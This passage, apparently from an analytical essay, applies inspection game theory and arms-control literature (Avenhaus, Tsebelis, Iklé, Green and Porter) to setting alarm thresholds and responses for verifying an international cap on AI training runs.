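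Delay leaves the inspector somewhat worse off in this model, but an alarm in the second period still stops the theft. An alarm after a secret training run has finished may stop nothing, so the small effect of the time factor is weak evidence about agreements with a short response window.

In the equilibria that Avenhaus and Zamir computed, it makes no difference that the violator can start a violation, see the first reading and stop if it looks bad. If the violator stopped after every reading above some level, the inspector would know that nothing more was going to happen after such a reading. It would gain nothing by waiting, so if it meant to raise an alarm at all, it would do so at once. In these equilibria, any reading bad enough to make the violator stop has already set off an alarm. Avenhaus and Zamir conjecture that every equilibrium has this form but did not prove it.

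Treating justified and false alarms equally also allows a second equilibrium, in which the party always violates and the inspector always raises an alarm, whatever the evidence. Avenhaus and Zamir describe this as open conflict and set it aside as uninteresting, but it deserves more attention in a political setting. A party that expects the same sanctions whether or not it complies has no reason to comply, and the inspector is then right to accuse it. This cannot happen in their one-period game, because a false alarm harms the party less than a justified one (*h* < *b*). The harm a response does to an innocent party therefore matters for stability as well as fairness.

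### Unknown payoffs, several kinds of party and simultaneous choice

Both sides in these games know all the payoffs. Avenhaus and Krieger write that in many applications, inspectors can estimate the payoffs only very roughly or not at all. The equilibrium is sensitive to such errors. In the worked case, an inspector that believes the penalty *b* is 4 uses a test with an 80% miss rate. If *b* is really 3, a violation is worth 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 to the party, so it always violates. If *b* is really 5, the party always complies. The 1% violation probability holds only if the inspector has the penalty exactly right, which is one of several reasons to be cautious about using it as a forecast.

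The games also assume a single kind of inspected party, but an international agency has to deal with many. Suppose it applied the test from the worked case to three states that stood to lose 2, 4 and 9 times the gain from cheating. The first would always cheat, the second would be indifferent and the third would never cheat. Avenhaus and Krieger recall a controversy at the IAEA over this problem. Administrators looked for a single required detection probability to cover states with different incentives, and the statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they wanted "a technical solution of a political problem". Such a figure can stand in for a judgement about one state's incentives, but not for judgements about several states whose incentives differ.

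In an agreement between two rival powers, each side is both inspector and inspected. Two governments are in this position in Gan's model of an AI pause, and each decides whether to pause or advance.

Finally, each side chooses without knowing what the other has chosen. Other assumptions are possible. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) studies a single inspector that stays in place while a population of short-sighted offenders reacts to it. Avenhaus and Zamir note that an inspector that can commit to a test in advance can give the party a positive reason to comply by making the test slightly stricter than the equilibrium one.

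That remedy still requires the inspector to know roughly what the party stands to gain and lose. A government that suspects a rival of hiding a data centre may be unsure whether the rival would always cheat, never cheat or weigh the odds first. It has to put a probability on each possibility to choose a threshold, so it needs a prior after all.

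## Prior beliefs versus equilibrium probabilities of cheating

Analysts who put the chance of a hidden data centre at 5% may be reporting their degree of belief before seeing the power readings, based on the rival's record on earlier treaties and what informants say about its leaders. Without any of that history, a game theorist can calculate how often a party with given payoffs would cheat in equilibrium. In the worked case with the curves two standard deviations apart, the answer was 1%, and it would be the same for any country with the same payoffs. Fresh intelligence about the rival's leaders changes the analysts' figure, but it changes the theorist's only if it changes the estimated payoffs.

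### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, argued that political scientists often confuse prior beliefs with equilibrium probabilities. People without an umbrella can rely on the probability of rain when deciding whether to stay at home, because the weather does not depend on their plans. But drivers in a hurry who wonder whether the police are on patrol face opponents who are also thinking about drivers. Tsebelis calls treating the police like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, make the same point about statistical tests, arguing that compliance and violation are not "states of nature" because the inspected party chooses between them.

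The argument about penalties has five steps:

1. The driver and the police each respond to what they expect the other to do.
2. No fixed pair of choices is stable.
3. In equilibrium both sides therefore mix, and a player mixes only if its options are equally good.
4. The rate of speeding must then be the rate at which the police are indifferent between patrolling and staying away, which depends on what the police gain and lose.
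5. The driver's fine is not one of those gains or losses.

A higher fine therefore reduces patrols and leaves speeding unchanged. Tsebelis extended the argument to regulation and international economic sanctions, and titled a later paper *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990).

O'Neill calls a similar mistake in arms control "myopic thinking" and gives a numerical example. A verification system returns one of two signals, "guilty" or "innocent". The old system signals guilt for 30% of violators and 20% of compliers, and a new one does so for 76% of violators and 10% of compliers. Under the old system, the equilibrium probability of cheating is 53%, so the probability of a violation after a guilty signal is 63%. An inspector that switched systems but kept its 53% prior would put that probability at 90%. But the other side also knows about the new system and cheats only 12% of the time, so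 the correct probability is 50%.

### Do penalties really make no difference?

Several critics accepted that the police are not like the weather but rejected the conclusion about penalties. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, found that it holds in some games and not in others, depending on how the players are linked. One such link is easy to see in the version of the game in *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), where the inspector keeps the fine. Let *c* be the cost of an inspection, λ the chance that an inspection catches a violator, *l* the violator's gain (and the inspector's loss) and *f* the fine. In equilibrium,

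probability of a violation = c/(λ(l + f)), and probability of an inspection = l/(λ(l + f)).

The fine now appears in both formulas. With c = 0.25, λ = 0.5 and l = 1, raising the fine from 4 to 9 cuts violations from 10% to 5% and inspections from 40% to 20%. The fifth step of Tsebelis's argument fails here because the fine is part of the inspector's payoff.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, objected that penalties do matter if the policy-maker moves first. They showed that even when both sides move at once, the result holds only if there are a few separate options and the changes in payoffs are small. They compared it to a shopper who must buy fifty apples or none. A modest fall in price may not change what the shopper buys, although the same shopper would have bought two or three apples if the shop sold them singly.

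In the small game from Kolokoltsov and Yang, the effect of lowering a violator's payoff when caught depends on the size of the change. If the payoff were 0.5, the party would always violate, however often the inspector came. Lowering it to −1, its value in the game, reduces the violation rate to 25%, but lowering it further to −4 does not reduce the rate any more.

Tsebelis was not persuaded, and *Penalty and Crime* (1993) reaches the same result with two models, one in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and one with many strategies. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) partly supports each side. In its model, people choose among several levels of compliance and the agency cannot commit itself to an inspection rate. The schedule of fines determines which levels people mix between, so a large change in fines can move them to different levels. But as long as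 they mix between the same two levels, the fines don't affect how often they choose each.

For arms control, the critics seem to be right. An inspector with graded evidence can make its test slightly stricter or looser, so its choices form a continuum, and in Avenhaus and Zamir's one-period game a heavier penalty reduced the probability of cheating from 1% to about 0.4%. Tsebelis is still right about the more general point that the other side, unlike the weather, chooses its actions strategically.

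Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, studied how better verification technology affects an agreement that no third party enforces. One of the "paradoxes of information" he derived is that the inspector uses the technology less often as it improves. In the formulas above, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.8 with the fine at 4 likewise lowers the inspection rate from 40% to 25%. A violator's overall chance of getting caught stays at 20%, the level at which the inspected side is indifferent between violating and complying, and violations fall from 10% to about 6%.

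Better technology can even lead to more cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, an improved test works especially well for an inspector that is slow to accuse. The inspector therefore becomes more cautious, which cuts its false alarm probability by 13.5 percentage points and its detection probability by half a point. The inspected party expects the extra caution, and the probability of cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%, though both sides still prefer the new test.

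### The case for using one's own beliefs

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, took nearly the opposite position to Tsebelis. They argued that a player should assign its own probability to the opponent's choice, as it would for any other uncertain event, and pick the best response. They rejected game theory's equilibrium concepts as rules for how to play.

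In Kolokoltsov and Yang's game, the inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the probability of a violation is 25%. It should always inspect if it believes the probability is 30%, and never if it believes the probability is 20%. The equilibrium advice to inspect two times in three is not particularly useful in either case. That advice only makes sense for an inspector that already expects the other side to play the equilibrium, and Kadane and Larkey would ask where that expectation comes from.

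Harsanyi (1982), in a comment with the same title, answered that they were ignoring information. A player often knows that its opponent is rational and expects rational play in return, and equilibrium theory works out the consequences. The inspector that puts the chance of a violation at 20% never inspects. If the other side can reconstruct this reasoning, it will violate every time, so 20% was a poor estimate for such an opponent. Harsanyi added that the theory can help a player form reasonable expectations even against opponents who are not fully rational.

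The disagreement is partly about what the inspector knows. Kadane and Larkey thought the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more than it does in standard game theory. A tax office that has audited the same trade for thirty years knows how often it has found cheating. It would be foolish to replace those frequencies with a calculation from guessed payoffs, as long as its audit policy stays roughly the same. The parties to a new AI agreement would have no such frequencies, so the other side's incentives are an obvious place to start in forming their beliefs.

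### What people do in the laboratory

Harsanyi's defence is weaker if real players do not behave as the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker tested this in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009), an experiment at the University of Leipzig in which 196 people made 5,880 decisions for money. Participants first earned money in a quiz. The computer then made half of them inspectors and half potential thieves. In each of thirty rounds, it put them into new groups of two inspectors and two potential thieves. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one potential thief and could pay 5 points to check, for a reward of 10 if there had been a theft.

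The fine for a detected theft was 6 points in fifteen rounds and 25 points in the other fifteen. Half the sessions began with the low fine and half with the high one. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages, with both orders combined.

| Fine | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 50% | 54–72% | 83% | 48–64% |
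| 25 points | 50% | 33–52% | 20% | 31–56% |

The heavier fine reduced inspections, as Tsebelis would expect, but by much less than predicted. It reduced theft more than it reduced inspections, even though in equilibrium theft should not have fallen.

Participants also did not simply maximise their payoffs given how often inspectors checked. With the low fine, theft pays on average if inspectors check less than 83% of the time. Inspectors checked far less often than that, yet participants chose not to steal in roughly a third of cases. With the high fine, theft loses money on average if inspectors check more than 20% of the time. They did, and participants still stole in a third to a half of cases. Rauhut and Junker reproduced this pattern with simulated players whose decisions were about half calculation and half random noise, but they acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise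 they chose.

It is unclear how far the experiment's results apply to governments. A state deciding whether to hide a data centre has staff to analyse the decision and much more at stake than a few euros, but it gets no practice rounds. Still, the experiment is evidence against using an equilibrium probability as a forecast. It is about as strong as evidence against assuming that the other side's behaviour is fixed, since thieves and inspectors both reacted when the fine changed.

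### A prior over kinds of party

The two readings can be combined in a game of incomplete information, where the inspector is unsure what kind of party it faces but expects each kind to respond to incentives. The prior is the inspector's belief about which kind it faces, and the probability of cheating follows from that belief and the payoffs.

Suppose the other side may be loyal, and never cheat, or an opportunist, which cheats when it pays. It may also be a determined violator that cheats whatever the risk. With the payoffs and evidence of the earlier worked case, which had only opportunists, the mixtures below give these equilibria:

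| Loyal | Opportunist | Determined violator | How often an opportunist cheats | Overall probability of cheating | Likelihood ratio needed | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% | always | 0.5% | 80 | 88% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 10% of the time | 1% | 40 | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 2% of the time | 1% | 40 | 80% |
| 85% | 10% | 5% | never | 5% | 8 | 51% |

In the row with 10% opportunists and no determined violators, if opportunists always cheated, the overall probability of cheating would be 10%, the inspector would act on fairly weak evidence, and cheating would not be worthwhile. If they never cheated, the inspector would ignore its alarms and cheating would be safe. In equilibrium, they cheat just often enough to make the overall probability 1%. It is also 1% in the row with 50% opportunists, so two governments could put the chance that the rival is an opportunist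 at 10% and 50% and still agree on the threshold.

In the top row, opportunists are so improbable that the inspector would not tighten its test even if every one of them cheated, so it can use 0.5% as an ordinary prior in the cost rule. It can use 5% the same way in the bottom row, because the chance of a determined violator justifies a test strict enough to deter every opportunist, and only determined violators still cheat. The Bayesian calculation is therefore correct at both ends of the range, while in between, incentives determine the probability of cheating.

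Weissenberger's treaty model has the same three kinds of party, but the inspector must stick to the test it chose at the start. When there are no determined violators and a challenge does not repair a violation, the inspector should give up verification if the probability of an opportunist is below a certain limit. That limit is the false alarm probability of the test that would deter an opportunist, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a missed violation. If the test has a 20% false alarm probability and a false alarm does half as much harm as a missed violation, the limit is 10%.

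O'Neill replaces the separate kinds with a continuous range of motives. His inspector does not know how much the other side would gain from cheating, only how probable each level of gain is. Every party in the model makes a definite choice, and cheats if its gain is above a cut-off. The improved test raised that cut-off from 0.467 to 0.884 on a scale from 0 to 1, which reduced the probability of cheating from 53% to 12%. The equilibrium probability describes the inspector's uncertainty about a rival that knows what it will do, which is a more plausible account of a government than a randomised decision to break a treaty.

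### Which figure could a treaty body defend?

A joint body monitoring the training cap would have trouble defending a prior based on history and intelligence reports, because the suspected state is a member, much of the evidence is secret, and the prior amounts to a statement about that member's honesty. A probability derived from incentives would be easier to defend, because it applies to any party in the same position and the body could publish the payoffs it assumed.

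Those payoffs would be guesses, however, because nobody can say with any confidence what a secretly trained model would be worth to the state that trained it. The signs at the suspicious industrial site have a likelihood ratio of 30 if the informant is independent. In the one-period game with opportunists only, the equilibrium test requires a ratio of 17 if a violator loses twice what it stood to gain, 40 if it loses four times as much and 96 if it loses nine times as much. The inspector should respond to the site in the first case but not in the other two, so the game does not settle whether to respond.

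A prior can also mislead, less visibly, when it is based on past compliance. Suppose the rival has complied for years under close monitoring, so analysts lower their estimate to 0.5%. The cost rule then gives the lenient test in the top row of the table above, under which an opportunist would gain by cheating. The rival did comply, but under the stricter test, so its record is weak evidence of what it will do once the inspector relaxes.

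The threshold would probably be more defensible if the body derived it from incentives, over a stated range of payoffs, and each government kept its own prior about what kind of rival it faces. Many disagreements about the rival's character would then leave the threshold unchanged. It would still matter if governments disagreed about whether the rival's leaders have already decided to train the model whatever happens, and intelligence officers are better placed to judge that than game theorists.

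## Announcing the test in advance and making the response credible

A body that has chosen a threshold can keep it secret or announce it to the parties. In the games described so far, the inspector and the inspected party choose at the same time, so the party responds to the test it expects. In an inspector leadership game, the inspector announces its test first and cannot change it afterwards.

The mathematician Michael Maschler introduced this idea, known as inspector leadership, in 1966. *Recursive Inspection Games* explains that Maschler's inspector uses a kind of roulette wheel to decide in each period whether to inspect. The other side knows the odds and can verify them, but it has to act before it learns the result. In 1991 Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir applied inspector leadership to tests that can raise false alarms. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) write in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential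 Inspector-Leadership Games* that various international safeguards systems already followed the principle.

### What the inspector gains

In the earlier worked case, with the curves two standard deviations apart, the equilibrium test had a false alarm probability of 0.23% and the party violated with probability 1%. If the inspector announces this same test and has to stick to it, the party always complies.

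The party complies even though it is indifferent between violating and complying, because otherwise there would be no equilibrium. If it violated some of the time, the inspector could do better by announcing a very slightly lower cut-off, which would make compliance the better choice and end the violations with almost no other loss. But for any cut-off that did this, a slightly higher one would also do it and be better still, so the inspector would have no best test. Maschler had simply assumed that an indifferent party would comply.

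Without commitment, the inspector loses about 0.009 on average, nearly all of it from violations. With commitment, it loses only from false alarms, an average of 0.2 × 0.0023, or about 0.0005. The party's expected payoff is the same in both games.

Avenhaus and Okada show that the best test still depends only on what the inspected party stands to gain and lose. Those gains and losses are hard to estimate, but a committed inspector can allow for this uncertainty by choosing a stricter test. The table uses the same evidence and inspector's costs as the worked case.

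| Cut-off (standard deviations) | Likelihood ratio at the cut-off | False alarm probability α | Miss probability β | Smallest penalty that deters (multiple of the gain) | Inspector's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.84 | 40 | 0.23% | 80% | 4.0 | 0.0005 |
| 2.5 | 20 | 0.6% | 69% | 2.3 | 0.0012 |
| 2.0 | 7 | 2.3% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.0046 |

The test in the bottom row deters a party that would lose only slightly more from a justified alarm than it would gain from an undetected violation. It raises ten times as many false alarms as the test in the top row, but the inspector loses only half as much as it did without commitment. The signs at the suspicious industrial site have a likelihood ratio of 30, so they would trigger a response under the second and third tests.

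Not every inspector would use its commitment to secure compliance. In Kolokoltsov and Yang's small game, the inspector gains 1 by catching a violator and loses 1 by inspecting a complier. If it inspects two times in three, its average payoff is −2/3 when the party complies and 0 when the party violates. It would therefore do best to announce a rate just below that and let the party violate. A tax office funded by its fines might be in this position, but the parties to a training cap should not be.

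### When every alarm is false

If the announcement ensures that the party complies, the problem that ruled out certain compliance in the earlier games returns. Any alarm must then be false, however high the likelihood ratio, so responding would lower the inspector's payoff by 0.2 without stopping a violation. An inspector that is free to decide at that point will not respond, and a party that foresees this has no reason to comply.

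Commitment therefore requires the inspector to respond to an alarm it believes is false. The inspector gains about 0.009 per test from being able to promise this, but loses more than twenty times as much whenever an alarm sounds.

An agreement could make the response automatic. For example, it might require that chip exports to a country stop the day after a power test gives a likelihood ratio above 20. This would also shorten the response lag. But an automatic rule needs a numerical likelihood ratio, and the two sides are unlikely to agree on one for an informant's report. The rule would also carry out mistaken responses as reliably as correct ones. A text on nuclear strategy excerpted on the blog Isegoria describes the same problem with missiles that can launch within fifteen minutes of a warning. They may deter well, but they force an awful choice when the warning is ambiguous.

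Automatic responses look much better if the first step does little harm to a complier. Suppose an alarm triggers the kind of site visit considered earlier, which does a complier 2% of the harm of a full response, and the penalty for a violator stays the same. Even without any commitment, the equilibrium probability of a violation then falls from 1% to about 0.02%, so the inspector's promise to respond matters less.

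Concern for its reputation could also lead the inspector to keep its commitment. Suppose that ignoring one alarm would permanently destroy its credibility and return both sides to the game without commitment. The inspector would then lose about 0.009 more in every later round, so accepting a loss of 0.2 now to respond is worthwhile only if it expects at least 23 more rounds. That is about two years of monthly tests or 23 years of annual ones, and longer if the inspector discounts the future. An AI agreement may not last that long. Reputation also doesn't help if only the inspector sees the readings, because nobody else will know that it ignored an alarm.

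A third possibility is to delegate the decision to a body bound by rules. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes how states have built such bodies since the 1960s, from the joint US–Soviet commission on strategic arms to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members of the UN Security Council have also taken on formal duties as a last resort under several treaties. Rules can oblige such a body to report what its test shows, but governments usually have to carry out the response. Roberts notes that East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's violations, and Middle Eastern states little in North Korea's, because those violations did not threaten them. Under a US–Chinese agreement, referral to the Security Council would bind neither side, since each has a veto.

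The inspector may not need to bind itself to a test if the rival might be a determined violator, because that possibility can justify a test that also deters opportunists. With the costs in the worked case, the inspector would choose to apply the three tests in the table if it put the chance of a determined violator at 1%, 2% and 5% respectively.

A good record weakens this answer, though it seems the most natural one for a government that distrusts its rival. Suppose the inspector uses the first test and starts with a 2% probability that the rival is a determined violator, which cheats in every round and has an 80% chance of passing each test. A complier almost always passes. After four clean results, the probability falls to about 0.8%, and the inspector would no longer respond to a borderline alarm. Opportunists could then start cheating again, although the agreement had apparently been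 working.

### Iklé's question

The Avenhaus and Krieger monograph quotes the aim of nuclear safeguards as deterrence "by the risk of early detection". Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that detection alone would not deter anyone, and that a potential violator must also fear that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He developed the point in "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, when the nuclear test ban was under negotiation.

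Iklé considered four kinds of consequence for a violation: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. The injured country might also decide that its long-term policies mattered more than responding to a violation it could no longer prevent.

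Restorative measures seemed too weak to him as well. A violator that escapes detection comes out ahead, and one that is caught is no worse off than it would have been without a treaty. Roberts quotes his summary of the violator's view, "heads you lose, tails we're even". In Avenhaus and Zamir's notation, the penalty *b* is then zero, and no test that ever misses a violation can deter. Even with a penalty of a tenth of the gain, the inspector would have to keep its miss rate below about 9%. (Losing the agreement may be a penalty in itself if the violator valued it. This matters for an AI pause, where the obvious response to a breach is to restart one's own development.)

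Iklé therefore wanted the injured country to be ready to go beyond restoration, which meant paying for more defence and risking a faster arms race. His problem differs from the leadership game's, because his inspector knows that the violation is real and still prefers not to respond. The two problems are likely to reinforce each other. A government that wants to avoid the expense and risk of responding can say that the evidence is too weak, and under a treaty that deters well, the evidence often will be too weak. Roberts suspects that American allies sometimes found it more convenient to argue about evidence of violations than to join in punishing them.

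### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study a defender that may not know whether an attack took place or who was responsible. Their work is motivated by cyberattacks, but a similar problem could arise under an AI agreement with several members if inspectors found a hidden data centre in a third country and could not tell who was using it.

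At most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a signal and decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. Retaliation reduces its target's payoff by 1. The defender gains *y* from retaliating against the guilty attacker and gets *y* − 1, a loss, from retaliating against an innocent one. It therefore retaliates when the probability of guilt is at least 1 − *y*, which is the cost rule again. An attacker attacks when its gain exceeds the resulting increase in its chance of suffering retaliation.

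Each side knows its own payoffs but is unsure of the other's. Some attackers may gain enough to attack whatever happens, and if so, alarms stay informative even without any commitment. The benefit *y* means the defender always wants to punish an attacker when it is sure of the attacker's guilt, so the model does not address Iklé's problem.

Attackers in this model help one another without meaning to. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more too. Baliga and colleagues cite the 2018 Winter Olympics, where American officials said Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to hide its attack on the opening ceremony.

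Better information strengthens deterrence if it reduces false alarms, or if it detects more attacks without making them harder to attribute. Deterrence is also stronger when an attack goes unnoticed than when it is blamed on the wrong party, because a misleading signal makes the defender less sure about the other potential attackers.

Detecting more attacks can backfire when the new detections are ambiguous. In one invented example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, and Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then learns to detect the attacks it had missed, but they look like Saudi ones. Iran can no longer be sure enough that an apparent Saudi attack is Saudi, so it stops retaliating for those attacks, and Saudi Arabia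 attacks at every opportunity. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran also becomes too unsure to punish apparent Israeli attacks, and in the new equilibrium both countries always attack.

More certainty can also do harm, even with a single attacker. In another example, a suspicious signal appears after 75% of attacks and 25% of the time when there was no attack. The attacker's gain is a third of what it would lose from retaliation, and the defender requires a 50% probability of guilt to retaliate. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks 25% of the time. If the defender can also find code that proves guilt, but only in a quarter of attacks, a suspicious signal without the code becomes weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 3. The defender then retaliates less often after such signals, and the attack rate rises to 33%.

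An AI inspectorate could face this problem if it learned to recover training logs from some hidden data centres. A suspicious site where it found no logs would look more innocent than before, and governments might start waiting for logs before responding.

Commitment reverses the result in this example. Before the discovery, a defender that could commit to a response would deter the attack by retaliating after two thirds of suspicious signals, and would hit an innocent party 17% of the time. After the discovery, it could deter the attack by retaliating whenever it finds the code and after one third of the other suspicious signals, which would hit an innocent party only 8% of the time.

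Baliga and colleagues find that commitment generally improves deterrence, but that the defender should not promise to retaliate more after every signal. It may do better to retaliate less when attribution is especially ambiguous. It should reserve the extra severity for the adversaries that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, the same authors advise the United States to respond aggressively when it has the right information and to accept that it cannot answer every cyberattack.

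They also show that acquiring a milder form of retaliation can weaken deterrence, because the defender may use it instead of a harsher one. Mild first steps under an AI agreement could create the same problem. A site visit avoids it only if the full penalty still follows when inspectors find a violation.

### Should the threshold be public?

Leadership works only if the inspected party knows the test. Publishing the test also makes the inspector's response more credible, because it is harder for the inspector to quietly raise its standard of proof after an awkward alarm. The objection is that a violator will learn how much it can do without triggering an alarm.

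That objection has some merit. Suppose the party in the worked case can commit a violation half the size, which brings half the gain and moves the suspicion score by one standard deviation instead of two. The penalty if caught is still four times the full gain. With the cut-off at 2.84, the inspector would detect only about 3% of these smaller violations, so the party would expect to gain from committing one. To deter them, the inspector would have to lower the cut-off to about 2.2, which raises the false alarm probability from 0.23% to 1.4%.

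Keeping the cut-off secret would not solve this. An inspector who secretly tosses a coin to choose between cut-offs of 2.5 and 3.5 raises false alarms 0.32% of the time and detects 19% of full-sized violations. A published cut-off with the same false alarm rate detects 23%. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that this fixed cut-off does at least as well as the coin toss against violations of any size. Secrecy helps only if the party believes the test is stricter than it is, and it does harm if the party believes the test is more lenient.

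The case for secrecy is stronger for the methods of collecting evidence. A violator that knows exactly how inspectors analyse power readings can disguise its training run, making the violation harder to distinguish from compliance. It can also move its work if it knows which site they will visit next. With Maschler's roulette wheel, everyone knows the odds but not the next result. An AI agreement could similarly publish the required likelihood ratio and the response that follows, but keep the choice of sites and some of the sensors secret. The parties would then have to trust the inspector's account of how well its secret sensors work, or let a body they both accept check it.

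## Where the costs of a false alarm and a missed violation come from

Whether or not the inspector publishes its test, the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The examples so far used assumed figures, such as a missed violation being nine times as bad as a false alarm. Models from economics and political science provide a way to derive the harm from each error. A false alarm is harmful mainly because the two sides lose cooperation when they respond to it, and a missed violation mainly because the violator gains power.

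### Punishing partners who did nothing wrong

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls when a firm overproduces, but also when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then restrict output again.

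In equilibrium no firm cheats, so when the price falls below the trigger, every firm knows that weak demand is the cause. They start a price war anyway, because otherwise a firm could overproduce without consequences and the restraint would not last. An inspector that has deterred all violations must likewise respond to alarms it believes are false. The cartel can follow through on its threat without any outside commitment, because a firm that expects the others to compete does best by competing too.

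Price wars can therefore be a sign that a cartel is working. In an example from Green and Porter, with figures close to estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. The firms spend a fifth of their time in price wars even though nobody has cheated. Likewise, an AI agreement is not necessarily failing if the parties occasionally suspend it.

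The cost of these episodes can be large. Suppose that an AI agreement is worth 1 a month to each party, and that each values a benefit next month at 99% of the same benefit now. That 99% is the discount factor, δ. An agreement that never ends is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Now suppose that any alarm ends the agreement for good, and that a false alarm sounds with probability α each month. The value V of the agreement is this month's benefit plus the discounted value of carrying on:

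V = 1 + δ(1 − α)V, so V = 1/(1 − δ(1 − α)).

With an α of 1%, the agreement is worth only about 50, because discounting works like a 1% chance each month that the agreement ends, and false alarms roughly double that chance.

The parties could also suspend the agreement for *n* months after an alarm and then resume it. In that case, Green and Porter's formula becomes

V = 1/(1 − δ + α(δ − δⁿ⁺¹)),

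and each alarm costs a party (δ − δⁿ⁺¹)V. The table compares ending the agreement with suspending it for 18 months.

| False alarm probability per month | Value if an alarm ends the agreement | Cost of one alarm | Value if an alarm suspends it for 18 months | Cost of one alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 99 | 100 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 90 | 98 | 16 |
| 1% | 50 | 50 | 86 | 14 |
| 5% | 17 | 17 | 55 | 9 |

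The cost of a false alarm depends on how often false alarms occur. If the chance of one is 5% a month, the agreement is unlikely to last long anyway, so ending it loses little. An inspector therefore has to estimate this cost and choose its test at the same time.

Green and Porter assume that all the firms see the same price. Two governments that rely on their own secret intelligence may disagree about whether an alarm has sounded, and a suspension that one considers justified may look like a breach to the other. A joint body that announces its findings would give them a common signal.

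### Shorter suspensions or stricter tests

George Downs and David Rocke applied this reasoning to arms control in a 1990 book. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) explains that under tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying whatever the other side did last, one false alarm can start a spiral of retaliation. If the two sides sometimes mistake compliance for a violation but never the reverse, tit-for-tat eventually leaves both violating permanently.

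Downs writes that the parties can reduce the damage by making the penalty smaller or, better, by making it larger and requiring more evidence before imposing it. They should require more evidence when the information is noisier.

To compare the two, suppose that a party gains *g* by cheating for one month, and that cheating raises the probability of an alarm from α to 1 − β. The threat of a suspension deters cheating if

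g ≤ (1 − β − α)(δ − δⁿ⁺¹)V.

If a suspicion score's compliance and violation curves are two standard deviations apart and the false-alarm rate α is 1%, the inspector detects 37% of violations, so cheating raises the probability of an alarm by 36 percentage points. If an alarm ends the agreement, this deters cheating that gains up to about 18 months' worth of cooperation. If cheating gains only 5 months' worth, an 18-month suspension is enough to deter it, and the shorter penalty raises the value of the agreement from 50 to 86 months' worth. Ending the agreement would not prevent any more violations, and both sides would lose more cooperation at every false alarm.

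A stricter test does even better in this example. If an alarm still ends the agreement, the inspector can raise its cut-off from 2.3 to 3.6 standard deviations and just deter a gain of 5. The false alarm probability drops to about 0.014% and the agreement is worth almost 99. This works because very high scores distinguish cheating from compliance better than moderately high ones. David Pearce makes this point about later work on cartels that he did with Dilip Abreu and Ennio Stacchetti, in a passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). Milder punishment for a wider range of signals usually loses efficiency, because the wider range separates good from bad behaviour less well.

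However, the stricter test misses 95% of violations in a given month. That does no harm if everybody responds to incentives, but it is a serious weakness if the rival may be a determined violator. The test also relies on the inspector knowing the extreme tail of the compliance curve. If 1% of compliant sites run computing loads that look exactly like a secret training run, any cut-off that catches such a run will keep α at 1% or higher. Shortening the suspension is then the better option.

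Political pressure also discourages high thresholds. Downs notes that leaders who use them can be accused of ignoring violations. They may then retaliate for violations that never happened, and cooperation breaks down more often than it needs to.

A false alarm does more harm under a more ambitious agreement, because deterring cheating takes a longer punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, calculate how long a punishment has to last to support tariff cuts of different sizes. With a discount factor of 0.95, a 5% cut needs a punishment of two periods, but even permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, finds that a cartel should generally produce more than the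 amount that would maximise its joint profit in any single period, and that noisier demand never makes it optimal to restrict output further. This suggests that parties to a training cap should consider a looser limit if their evidence is poor, since it would give them less reason to cheat and let them use milder responses.

Governments seem to pair demanding commitments with stronger enforcement. Downs reports a correlation of 0.74 across fifty environmental treaties between how much a treaty changed behaviour and how strong its enforcement provisions were. He calls the measure of change crude, and the correlation does not show that enforcement caused the change.

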